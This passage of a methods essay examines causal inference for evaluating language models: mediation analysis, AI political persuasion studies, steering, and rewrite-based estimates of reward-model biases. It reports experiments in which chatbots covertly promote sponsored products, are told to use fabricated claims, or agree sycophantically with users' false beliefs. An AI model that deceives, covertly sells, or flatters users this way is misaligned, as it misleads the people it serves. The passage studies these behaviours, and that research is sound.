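Confounders are correlated with the trait by definition, so removing everything that is correlated with the trait can remove them too. The worked example from the start shows how much this matters. Agreement raises errors by 0.5, warmth has no effect, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. Residual-control regression predicts warmth from agreement. Residualising the control does the reverse and replaces agreement, B, with B − 0.6 × A. The error score can then be rewritten as

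Y = 0.5 × B + e = 0.3 × A + 0.5 × (B − 0.6 × A) + e

A regression on warmth and the residualised control gives warmth a coefficient of 0.3, the same as with no control, because the residualised control is uncorrelated with warmth. In a linear regression, this holds for any number of embedding dimensions. More flexible estimators, such as the random forests that Feldman and colleagues used, may recover some of the confounding from the residuals, but they are not guaranteed to.

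Neubrander and colleagues tested a similar remedy, LEACE, on simulated documents in which the confounders were topics. LEACE erases all linear information about a trait from a representation. The true effect was 0.5, and the table shows averages over 1,000 simulations.

| Controls | Bias | Texts with a probability outside 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | – |
| All topics | 0.019 to 0.090, depending on the estimator | 99.98% |
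| All topics, with the trait erased | 0.110 | 0.02% |
| Topics learned after deleting the trait's words | 0.009 | 1.7% |

Erasing the trait gave nearly perfect overlap, but the estimate was as biased as the one without controls. With this kind of data, the full set of topics was a better control, despite its very poor overlap.

The simulations by Feldman and colleagues could not reveal this problem because they generated the outcomes from the residualised embeddings, so nothing that residualising discarded could influence the outcome. The results are good evidence that raw embeddings make poor controls, but they do not show that residualised ones retain the confounders. A plain difference in means would have been a useful comparison. Where the simulated outcome depended linearly on the embedding, this difference should have been close to the true effect of 5, because residualising had already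 equalised the groups' average embeddings.

Neubrander and colleagues propose the alternative in the last row of the table, which is to delete or mask the words that define the trait before computing the representation. If the remaining text reveals nothing about the trait beyond what the confounders reveal, overlap is at least as good as it would be with the confounders themselves. On Amazon reviews with simulated yes-or-no outcomes, masking positive and negative words reduced the bias from 0.15 to 0.03 under weak confounding and from 0.23 to 0.10 under strong confounding. However, the simulated confounders came from the text left after masking, so masking could not have removed them.

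Masking also works only when a known list of words defines the trait. No list fully covers warmth, and a phrase like "you're absolutely right" expresses both warmth and agreement, so deleting it removes part of the confounder along with the trait.

### Whether the assumption can be checked

The second of the three conditions rules out losing a confounder. In the worked example, two replies can have the same residualised agreement while one is a standard deviation warmer. The warmer reply agrees with the user more by 0.6, so δ is 0.6. With L = 0.5, Lδ is 0.3, which is the entire false effect, so the guarantee holds but permits all the bias that the method was supposed to remove.

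The second condition concerns everything in the text apart from the trait. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers generally have no separate measurement of this, so an evaluator can't verify the condition from the data. The first condition, overlap, is easy to check, but passing that check is no evidence that the second holds, because replacing the embedding with a constant would give perfect overlap without controlling for anything.

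Daoud, Johansson and Jerzak (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Treatment Leakage in Text-Based Causal Inference*, define successful removal of trait information more precisely. The cleaned text must keep all of its information about the confounder and reveal nothing more about the trait once the confounder is known. They study texts that stand in for an unmeasured confounder, such as documents about countries that borrow from the International Monetary Fund. Moderate removal worked best, while overly strict removal made the estimates worse. Feng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation*, similarly warn that if a representation is penalised during training for revealing the trait, chance correlations can cause the penalty to suppress useful information too.

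It is hard to tell from a classifier's accuracy whether the right amount of information has been removed from an embedding. In the log above, agreement alone predicts warmth correctly for 80% of replies, so a classifier using the correct control should also be 80% accurate. An accuracy of 99% would mean that the embedding still contains warmth, and 50% would mean that agreement has been removed too. But an evaluator with a real log does not know the target accuracy, because it depends on the true confounders. Even an accuracy of exactly 80% could come from leftover traces of warmth.

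The evaluator can partly check whether residualising the embeddings removed too much information about confounders they can name. For example, people could score agreement in a random sample of replies, and the evaluator could test whether warm and cold replies with similar residualised embeddings still differ in agreement. If they do, the residualising removed too much. The check cannot detect the loss of confounders that nobody thought to score, which are the ones the evaluator needed the embedding to control for.

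## Mediation analysis

The methods so far isolate the effect of one trait by holding other traits fixed. Mediation analysis divides the total effect into a part that passes through a mediator and a part that does not. For example, if warmth training makes a model less accurate, an evaluator can ask how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the model agreeing with users more often.

### Direct and indirect effects

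Let T be 1 for the warm model and 0 for the original. M(1) and M(0) are the values that the mediator takes under each version (here, whether the model agrees with a mistaken user). Y(t, m) is the outcome when the version is t and the mediator has the value m. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, use this notation to define three effects:

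- The controlled direct effect is Y(1, m) − Y(0, m). Someone sets the mediator to the same value m under both versions, and only the version changes.
- The natural direct effect is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)). The version changes, but the mediator keeps the value it would have had in the original model.
- The natural indirect effect is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)). The version stays the same, and the mediator moves from its value in the original model to its value in the warm one.

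The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. "Natural" here refers to the mediator's own value, not to the natural effect of a text. A length-adjusted model ranking instead estimates a controlled direct effect by setting the length difference to zero.

Suppose the original model agrees with 20% of mistaken users and the warm model with 60%, and that within each model it is a matter of chance which users get agreement. The error rates are:

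| | Model does not agree | Model agrees | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 40% | 16% |
| Warm model | 10% | 60% | 40% |

The total effect of warmth training on the error rate is 24 percentage points. The controlled direct effect is 0 if the model never agrees and 20 points if it always does. To get the natural direct effect, we combine the warm model's error rates with the original model's 20% agreement rate. This gives an overall error rate of 20%, 4 points above the original model's. The remaining 20 points are the natural indirect effect, so agreement accounts for 83% of the total effect.

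We could also have started from the original model and raised only its agreement to 60%. Its error rate would then be 28%, so agreement would account for 12 of the 24 points, or 50%, and the other 12 would be direct. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because warmth makes agreement more harmful, and each assigns that interaction to a different path. A claim that agreement explains some share of an effect is therefore incomplete without specifying which version the calculation held fixed.

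### The two-regression procedure

The usual way to estimate these effects uses two regressions:

M = a × T + e₁

Y = c × T + b × M + e₂

Here a is the treatment's effect on the mediator, b is the mediator's effect on the outcome, and c is the direct effect. The indirect effect is a × b. If the treatment might change the mediator's effect, the analyst adds a term k × T × M to the second regression, and the indirect effect becomes a × b with the treatment off and a × (b + k) with it on. In the example, a is 0.4, b is 0.3 and k is 0.2, which produces the 12 and 20 points.

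An older, popular version of the procedure, which the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny proposed in 1986, also requires a significant total effect. Imai and colleagues show that this is unnecessary, because direct and indirect effects can cancel. The total effect can also be harder to estimate than the indirect effect. In a trial of job-search workshops for 1,801 unemployed people, the estimated indirect effect on depression through greater confidence in job hunting was −0.016 on a five-point scale, with an interval that excluded zero. The total effect was about three times as large, at −0.047, but its interval ran from −0.120 to 0.023.

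That trial is the running example of Imai, Keele and Tingley, in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, who set out what has to be true for such estimates to be causal. They call the main assumption sequential ignorability, and it has two parts:

1. Among people with the same characteristics before the treatment, the treatment is unrelated to the outcomes and mediator values they would have under either condition.
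2. Among people with the same treatment and the same prior characteristics, the mediator is also unrelated to the outcomes they would have. In other words, it is as good as random.

Every value of the mediator must also be possible in both conditions, which is the overlap requirement again. How the mediator came to have its value must not affect the outcome. If a reply written with three factual claims persuades differently from one that an evaluator cut from ten claims to three, the definitions above become ambiguous.

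If warmth training also makes replies longer, and length affects both agreement and errors, then length is a confounder of the mediator (agreement) and the outcome (errors) that the treatment affects. Imai and colleagues point out that simply adding such a confounder to the regression is not enough, even if it is measured perfectly, because the data do not determine the natural effects without further assumptions.

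The two-regression version also assumes linear relationships and an accurately measured mediator. Random error in the mediator shrinks b, the estimated effect of the mediator on the outcome, so part of the indirect effect is counted as direct.

### Randomising the treatment does not randomise the mediator

Random assignment guarantees the first part of sequential ignorability but doesn't help establish the second. The researcher controls who gets the persuasive chatbot, but how the conversation goes depends on both the chatbot and the participant.

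Suppose researchers randomly assign people to a chatbot with a persuasive prompt (T = 1) or a plain one (T = 0). M is the number of claims the chatbot makes, on some convenient scale, and Y is the change in the participant's attitude. Nobody has measured U, the participant's interest in the topic. Interested people ask more questions, which draws more claims out of the chatbot, and they are also readier to change their minds:

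M = T + U + noise

Y = 0.5 × T + 0.5 × U

U and the noise are independent of each other and of T, and each has a variance of 1. M does not appear in the equation for Y, so claims persuade nobody. The true indirect effect is 0, and the total effect of 0.5 is entirely direct. The procedure gives something else:

1. The regression of M on T gives a = 1, which is correct.
2. Within each condition, M varies because of U and the noise, so its variance is 2. Its covariance with Y is 0.5, which comes from U alone. The second regression therefore gives b = 0.5 / 2 = 0.25.
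3. The estimated indirect effect is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, and the estimated direct effect is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

Half of the effect appears to pass through a mediator that has no causal effect. With 1,000 conversations split evenly between the conditions, the 95% interval for the indirect effect would be about 0.20 to 0.30, which excludes the true value of 0.

The estimate of the direct effect is also wrong, because the prompt and the participant's interest both affect the number of claims, which makes that number a collider. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with the persuasive prompt tend to involve less interested participants, since the prompt led to claims that would otherwise have required more interest. This makes the prompt's direct effect look smaller than it is.

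Without the noise in M, the procedure would attribute the whole effect to claims. It could also underestimate or miss a real indirect effect, because sceptical people may demand more evidence and still be harder to persuade.

Imai and colleagues discuss a similar real case, a 1997 experiment in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The researchers wanted to know whether the report changed tolerance of the rally by changing how much students cared about public order. They could randomise which version students watched, but not how much students cared about order. Conservative students may care more about order and, in some cases, be more sympathetic to the Klan, so ideology could act as U.

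No test on the data can rule out an omitted factor, but an analyst can calculate how strongly the errors in the two regressions would have to correlate for the indirect effect to vanish. In the invented example, the required correlation is 0.71. In the job-search trial, Imai and colleagues found that a correlation of around −0.2 would be enough, so a fairly modest omitted factor could explain that result.

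### Claims per conversation in AI persuasion

The largest application to language models concerns political persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation. The researchers randomised the model, its training, whether it had information about the participant, and which of eight persuasion strategies its prompt described. GPT-4o then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. (Its counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.)

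The most successful strategy was to present many facts and evidence. It moved attitudes by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 for a prompt that told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the randomised conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

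These percentages come from a two-stage regression:

1. A machine-learning model predicts the average number of claims in each condition.
2. A linear regression uses that prediction, along with each participant's earlier attitude, to predict the attitude afterwards.
3. The researchers compare the improvement in fit with the best that the conditions could achieve, which they estimate by predicting the average attitude change in each condition directly.

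If earlier attitudes explained 70% of the variance in later ones, and the conditions could raise this to 71%, then claims would explain 44% of the variation between conditions by raising it to 70.44%. The 44% therefore describes differences between persuasive chatbots, not the share of a chatbot's persuasive effect that passes through claims.

Comparing averages per condition removes the confounding by interest in the invented example. Random assignment gives every condition participants of roughly equal average interest, so interest cannot explain why some conditions have both more claims and more persuasion. But an average also reflects everything else that the condition changed. In the example, the persuasive prompt raises the average number of claims by 1 and the average attitude by 0.5. A line through the two averages has a slope of 0.5 and explains 100% of the difference between them,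 even though claims still have no effect on attitude. The comparison is valid only if prompts and training persuade through claims alone, or if their other effects are unrelated to the number of claims. Imai and colleagues object to a similar method, instrumental variables, because it assumes in advance that no other mechanism operates.

The results contain some evidence of other mechanisms. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which of several candidate replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the chatbot's replies. For open-weight models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The true share could be higher, since an extra claim may add more persuasion in a conversation with few claims. Still,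 the chosen replies were probably better in ways that a count of claims doesn't measure.

### Do false claims persuade?

The most persuasive conditions were often the least accurate. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. This raises the question of whether the false claims caused the persuasion.

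Hackenburg and colleagues regressed the average attitude change in each condition on both the number of inaccurate claims and the total number of claims. In none of their studies did inaccurate claims have a significant positive coefficient. It would be easy to misread this as showing that false claims do not work. Suppose each accurate claim adds p points of persuasion and each inaccurate claim adds q. With N claims in total, of which F are inaccurate, persuasion is

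p × (N − F) + q × F = p × N + (q − p) × F

The coefficient of inaccurate claims is therefore q − p, which is how much more a false claim persuades than a true one. A value of zero means that the two persuade equally well. This suggests that lying gives a chatbot no advantage, but also that readers may not notice when a claim is false.

The researchers also tested this experimentally by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. It persuaded people slightly less than the same model with the standard facts-and-evidence prompt, by 0.73 points (p = 0.157; 95% interval about −1.7 to 0.3), so the instruction itself is unlikely to have helped much. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether falsehood affects persuasion.

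### Why AI out-persuades human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments comparing models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. The AI still moved attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public.

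To test whether the number of claims explains this advantage, the researchers regressed final attitude on the logarithm of the number of claims and an indicator for AI or human. The indicator's coefficient was −0.9 points (95% interval −3.0 to 1.1), so the direct effect of being an AI was not distinguishable from zero.

The AI made about 37 claims per conversation, while the debaters made around three. Hardly any human conversations had close to 37 claims. This lack of overlap is a serious problem because the estimate depends on the assumption that persuasion rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of claims over that whole range. The coefficient of −0.9 also excludes a group of AI conversations with about 12 claims each. Including them changes the coefficient to 1.4, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0. Neither coefficient is significant, but the second is compatible with a direct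 effect of a few points. As in the invented example, nobody randomised how many claims each participant heard.

The intermediate group comes from an experiment in which Hackenburg and colleagues intervened on the conversation itself. They limited the AI in one condition to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed. They also gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The unconstrained AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The constrained AI's advantage over them was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

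| | Unconstrained AI | Constrained AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Seconds before a reply | under 1 | 92 | 110 |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 | about 4.6 |
| Persuasion compared with unconstrained AI | – | −4.2 points | −4.1 points |

(The debaters' 4.6 follows from the finding that coaching added about 1.6 claims, an increase of 54%.)

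The researchers randomised the constraint, so the estimate of its total effect is reliable. An AI loses about 4 points when it has to write short messages slowly. But the constraint changed more than the claims. Messages became less than a fifth as long, and participants waited a minute and a half for each one. Participants also rated the AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, with both ratings falling by about 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. They felt less understood (by 6.8 points) and enjoyed the conversation less (by 6.4), but found their partner more human-like (by 7.5).

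The two informational ratings fell more than the others, which Hackenburg and colleagues take as evidence that claims are the mechanism. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Participants gave the ratings after the conversation, so those who had changed their minds may have rated the arguments as stronger for that reason. Ratings of feeling understood and enjoyment also fell more than half as much as the informational ratings. If warmth and rapport persuade people, their decline could explain some of the lost 4 points.

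The table allows a rough check on whether the number of claims explains the results. When the AI was constrained, its claims fell from 37 to 12 and its effect fell by 4.2 points. If the effect depended only on the logarithm of the number of claims, the constrained AI should have beaten the coached debaters, who made 4.6 claims, by about 3.6 points. They tied, and 3.6 is well outside the interval. Total words fit these three conditions better. Multiplying words per message by turns gives about 1,900 words for the unconstrained AI, 350 for the constrained AI and 280 for the debaters. The same calculation using total words predicts that the constrained AI would beat the debaters by about 0.6 points, which is inside the interval.

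Three averages are not enough to show which explanation is right. The debaters may have persuaded people more with each claim, and when the researchers put claims and words into the same model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. The researchers also mention that long, instant messages may have left people less time to think of counterarguments. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary the number of claims, message length and delay independently, for example with an AI that writes long messages containing few claims, or short ones without the delay.

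Coaching seems to offer such a test on the human side, but its result fits the claims explanation about as well as it fits no effect. Coaching increased claims by 54% and raised persuasion by only 1.0 point, which was not significant. At the rate implied by the AI conditions, 54% more claims should add about 1.6 points. The interval for coaching ran from −0.5 to 2.5, which includes both 1.6 and zero.

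### Eleven mediators at once

Researchers often have several candidate mediators. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book, most of them with the help of a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored". When the chatbot was instructed to promote these books, 61.2% of participants picked one, compared with 40.7% when it was also instructed to hide the promotion.

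To explain this gap of 20.5 percentage points, the researchers coded each conversation for eleven strategies, such as tailoring a recommendation to the user's tastes or adding caveats about unsponsored books. When they added all eleven to the outcome regression together, the gap shrank to 8.8 points, so the strategies appeared to mediate 57% of the original gap.

Each strategy's contribution is again its coefficient multiplied by the change in its use between open and hidden promotion. Flat, perfunctory descriptions of the other books had a coefficient of 18.9 points. The difference in how often the chatbot gave them to sponsored and unsponsored books was 42 percentage points with open promotion and 8 with hidden promotion, so they contribute roughly 0.34 × 18.9 = 6.4 points. Caveats had the largest coefficient, 20.9 points, but the difference fell less, from 55 percentage points to 38, so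 they contribute only about 3.6 points.

The change in each strategy's use is a causal effect of the instructions, because the researchers randomised those. The coefficients are not causal effects, because the chatbot chose its strategies in response to each user. For example, someone who describes their favourite novels in detail makes a tailored recommendation easy and may also be more open to one. Salvi and colleagues say that the coefficients are partial associations and that features of the conversation could have produced both the strategy and the sale.

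The percentages also depend on which mediators are included. When the researchers replaced the strategies with measures of writing style, such as word count and how confident the language sounded, style accounted for 74% of the gap. Since 57% and 74% add up to more than 100%, the two sets must share much of what they explain. Word count was the most important style measure, and Salvi and colleagues think it probably captures the same thing as the perfunctory descriptions. With both sets in the regression, only 1.7 points of the gap remained. Together, the measured features can predict nearly all of the difference between the two conditions, but this gives little basis for deciding how much each contributes, especially as some may cause others. For example, tailoring a recommendation will usually make a chatbot write more.

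A strategy can also look irrelevant because the chatbot almost always uses it. In open promotion, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. This strategy was not significantly associated with sales, but too few conversations lacked it for a meaningful comparison.

One of the study's mediation results is much more reliable. In another group, which saw "Sponsored" labels and a warning, the estimated indirect effect through the strategies was close to zero (0.6 points) because the labels barely changed how the chatbot behaved. When a treatment does not change a mediator, it has no indirect effect through that mediator, whatever the mediator's coefficient is.

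### Mediators inside the model

Researchers can also look for mediators in a model's internal activations. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked whether low confidence causes models to decline to answer questions. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option to abstain. Steering the model towards higher or lower confidence moved its abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%.

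A mediation analysis then divided this effect between two mediators. A shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers accounted for 67.1% of the total effect. A change in policy, meaning how likely the model was to abstain at a given level of confidence, accounted for 26.2%.

In a logistic regression, direct and indirect effects do not sum exactly to the total effect, so these percentages are not parts of a whole. On the scale of the regression, the total effect was −0.82, the two indirect effects were −0.55 and −0.22, and the direct effect was −0.32. The last three add up to −1.09, or 133% of the total effect. As a share of that sum, the confidence path would account for about half.

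A more basic problem is how the researchers built the mediators. "Confidence" in an option is the probability that the model gives to that option's number as its next output, and the model always outputs the most probable one. It therefore abstains exactly when its confidence in abstaining exceeds its highest confidence in any real answer. The first mediator is the change in the gap between those two quantities, so it nearly restates the outcome. Even a steering vector that only promoted the abstention option would have to work through this gap. The policy mediator has a similar weakness, because the researchers calculate it from curves fitted to the abstention decisions it is supposed to explain.

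Kumaran and colleagues explicitly assume that nothing unmeasured confounds steering and abstention, and that steering changes confidence before confidence changes abstention. They add that comparing each question with itself removes stable differences between questions, and that the two mediators are only weakly correlated. The first assumption holds by design, since the researchers set the steering. But they do not state the second part of sequential ignorability, that nothing else confounds the mediator and the outcome. If steering also changed something like general caution, which then affected both confidence and abstention, comparing each question with itself would not remove that confounding.

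The study's better evidence for a role of confidence is a separate measurement of GPT-4o's confidence on the same questions, taken with no option to abstain. This measure does not include the outcome, abstention, and it predicted later abstention far better than question difficulty or topic did.

### Exchanging the mediator's value

A researcher can produce Y(1, M(0)) in a language model by running both conditions, recording the mediator in condition 0 and inserting it in condition 1. With people, Y(1, M(0)) is always hypothetical, because nobody can be in both conditions at once. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) use this method in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* to find out how a model's output comes to follow either the prompt or its training when the two conflict. Some of their prompts assert that the grass is "definitely purple", while others mention "an unverified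 rumor" that it is purple. Models repeat the false colour much more often when the prompt presents it as definite.

The researchers first found a direction in the model's activations that separates authoritative wording from doubtful wording, using prompts with true claims. Then, for matched pairs of prompts with false claims, they swapped the activation values along this direction at eight layers, without changing the rest of the activations there. The swap closed 68% of the gap in Qwen2.5 7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B. Swaps along random directions had almost no effect.

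"Gap closure" here adds the effects of both exchanges, so a perfect mediator would score 200%. Suppose a model repeats the false claim for 90% of authoritative prompts and 10% of doubtful ones. If the exchange lowers the 90% to 63% and raises the 10% to 37%, each change is 27 points of the 80-point gap, or 34%, and the sum is 68%. The average indirect effect is therefore half the reported closure, or 34%, 28% and 15% of the total effect in the three models.

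This design assumes that the exchanged values encode only authority. It does not need the mediator to be as good as randomly assigned, because the researchers set its value. Shih and colleagues tested the assumption when they tried to capture more of the effect in Qwen. On new facts, the average indirect effect through the original direction was 33% of the total effect. Adding one more direction raised this to 69%, and adding three raised it to 84%.

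The researchers also built sets of directions in the same way after shuffling the labels that marked which prompts were authoritative. The shuffled sets did at least as well as the real one in all 99 attempts with two directions, and in 66 of 99 with four. The added directions change which source the model follows, but they are not specific to authority, so the earlier result can't be taken as a nearly complete explanation of how the model handles authority. We should expect a mediator to lose some specificity as it grows. In the extreme case, exchanging the model's entire final activations would swap the two answers and "mediate" 100% of the effect, whatever name the researcher gave those activations.

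A direction can also carry information about a trait without having much influence on behaviour. In questions about countries and US states, a direction learned from one set of questions separated authoritative from doubtful prompts in the other almost perfectly. Exchanging values along it at any single layer barely changed the answers. The largest effects were 0.014 and 0.038, compared with authority gaps of 0.454 and 0.492. This is only weak evidence that the direction has little influence on the answers, because single-layer exchanges also had smaller effects than multi-layer exchanges in the colour task, and the researchers did not try multi-layer exchanges for countries and states.

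## Changing one trait by rewriting, steering or training

An evaluator can change the trait and see whether the outcome changes too, instead of adjusting for confounders. If sad messages make a model's replies both warmer and more prone to error, the evaluator can make the model warmer and send the same messages to the original and the warmer version, so that sadness cannot explain a difference in their errors.

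This works only if the intervention changes warmth alone. Suppose it raises warmth by ΔA and agreement by ΔB. If a is the effect of warmth on errors and b is the effect of agreement, errors rise by a × ΔA + b × ΔB. Dividing by the change in warmth gives the evaluator's estimate:

a + b × (ΔB / ΔA)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for an omitted trait, a + b × d, but the slope now comes from the tool rather than from how the traits occur together in a log. In the worked example, a is 0 and b is 0.5, so a tool that raises agreement by 0.6 for every unit of warmth produces a false effect of 0.30, the same as the log did. If the tool raised agreement by only 0.1 per unit, the false effect would be 0.05.

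An off-target change can be part of the target trait's effect. For example, extra agreement counts toward the total effect of warmth, unless the tool caused it in some way other than by changing warmth.

### Rewriting a text twice

To study how a trait affects readers or judges, an evaluator can ask a language model to rewrite each text with more or less of the trait and change nothing else. But rewriters also make other changes, such as fixing typos and tidying the formatting, so comparing the originals with the rewrites measures the effects of those changes too.

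Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, cancel such artefacts by comparing the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. They study reward models, which score replies during the training of chatbots. Let R(y) be the score of a text y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be the rewriter's versions of it with and without the trait. For a text that has the trait, the estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

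and for a text that lacks it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The overall estimate is the average over all texts. The calculation doesn't use the original text's score, so a flaw that the rewriter always removes is absent from both sides of the comparison.

The researchers tested this on a trait that should not matter, which was whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to start with the other kind of letter, and rewrote the result back. Two of the reviews received these scores:

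| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

A single rewrite compares the first two columns. Starting with a vowel appears to lower the first review's score by 2.0 points and leave the second's unchanged, an average effect of −1.0. The double rewrite compares the last two columns and gives effects of 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05. Across the full set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of the original reviews both moved further from zero as Reber and colleagues introduced more misspellings, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

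The same problem arises when rewriting for length, even without planted typos. One casually written forum answer about video games scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, but shortening it again lowered the score only to 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 if the longer version is compared with the original, but 0.007 if it is compared with the second rewrite. Most of the gain probably came from tidier prose. For several leading reward models, plain comparisons gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than the double rewrite, and Reber and colleagues suggest that the models' apparent bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

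The cancellation depends on two assumptions. First, the rewriter's off-target changes must have the same distribution whether it is adding or removing the trait. Second, they must change the score by the same amount whether or not the trait is present. Typo correction satisfies the first assumption because GPT-4o fixes typos in both directions. Agreement probably would not. If a request for more warmth adds phrases like "you're right" and a request for less deletes them, the warm version will contain more agreement than the cold one no matter how many times the text is rewritten. The double rewrite removes the effect of changes made to every text, but it cannot separate two traits that the rewriter changes together. With a ratio of 0.6, it would leave the entire false effect of 0.30.

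The first assumption also fails if changes accumulate, for example because each pass makes the text a little more polished. The version with the trait is then more polished than the version without it in texts that started with the trait, and less polished in the others. These errors have opposite signs and cancel if half of the texts started with the trait. If 80% did, 60% of the error remains.

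Some texts can't sensibly be rewritten to have the trait. For example, when GPT-4o had to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues used only datasets in which they judged, from reading samples, that the trait was well defined.

An alternative is to assemble the texts from fixed parts. For *FIGS* (2026), an evaluation designed to detect sycophancy without penalising empathy, a language model wrote 50 pairs of replies to people seeking advice. The replies in each pair share a warm opening sentence and two or three sentences of reasoning, and each is 90 to 140 words long. One ends with the conclusion that the facts support, and the other endorses the user's view regardless. If a judge scores the two differently, the warm opening cannot be the reason, but a difference in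 coherence could be, because the endorsement may not follow from the shared reasoning.

### Steering along a difference in means

Steering changes the model instead of the text, so it suits questions about dispositions. A model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, its activations. The most common way to find a steering direction is to subtract one average from another:

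w = average activation in examples with the trait − average activation in examples without it

During generation, the researcher adds α × w to the activations at some layer of the model. A positive α should increase the trait and a negative one should reduce it.

The vector w contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. If the warm examples are 2 units further along a warmth direction and also 1.2 units further along an agreement direction, steering with w adds 0.6 units of agreement with every unit of warmth. Feldman and colleagues tried to adjust for this kind of problem statistically, with residualised embeddings. A better remedy is to choose examples in which the traits do not occur together.

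Vennemeyer and colleagues did this with arithmetic problems and simple factual questions, independently varying whether the user's claim was correct and whether the reply praised the user. From these examples they computed separate directions for sycophantic agreement (with a wrong claim), genuine agreement (with a correct one) and sycophantic praise. In each cell below, the first number is the change in the behaviour they steered and the second is the largest change in either of the other two, both in percentage points averaged over layers.

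| Direction | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

This is good evidence that praise and agreement are separate, but much weaker evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate from each other. Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that the models could answer, so before steering, the models agreed with nearly every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones. The researchers therefore steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single direction for agreement in general would have produced the same pattern, since steering it up could only add agreement with incorrect claims and steering it down could only remove agreement with correct ones.

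The similarity between the directions is more informative. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered the model on harder, unfiltered questions, where it went along with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers before steering. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours, and steering along the genuine direction changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much.

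Results were mixed in longer conversations where the user keeps pressing a false assumption. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for steering towards genuine agreement. But the two had similar effects on how often the model reversed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 reversals per conversation respectively.

### Personas that change other traits

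Developers more often steer a model with a written persona. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, measured what else such prompts change. They told GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as someone high or low in one trait of the HEXACO personality model, which has six: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The models then filled in a 100-item questionnaire. For a target trait k and another trait j, the dose-adjusted coupling is

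(score on j with the persona − default score on j) / (score on k with the persona − default score on k)

with all scores in human standard deviations. This is the ratio ΔB / ΔA from the start of this section. Dividing by the change in the target allows a fair comparison between a model that follows the persona strongly and one that barely responds. It also makes the ratio unstable when the target hardly moves. Asking Llama to be highly conscientious raised its conscientiousness by only 0.008 standard deviations, so an off-target change of 0.1 would have given a coupling of 12.5. Feng and colleagues excluded that case.

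They compared the couplings with the corresponding regression slopes among 25,914 people. The error in the table is the average distance between a model's couplings and the human slopes. The cosine measures whether the other traits move in the same pattern as they do in people.

| Model | Error, low → high personas | Cosine, low → high personas |
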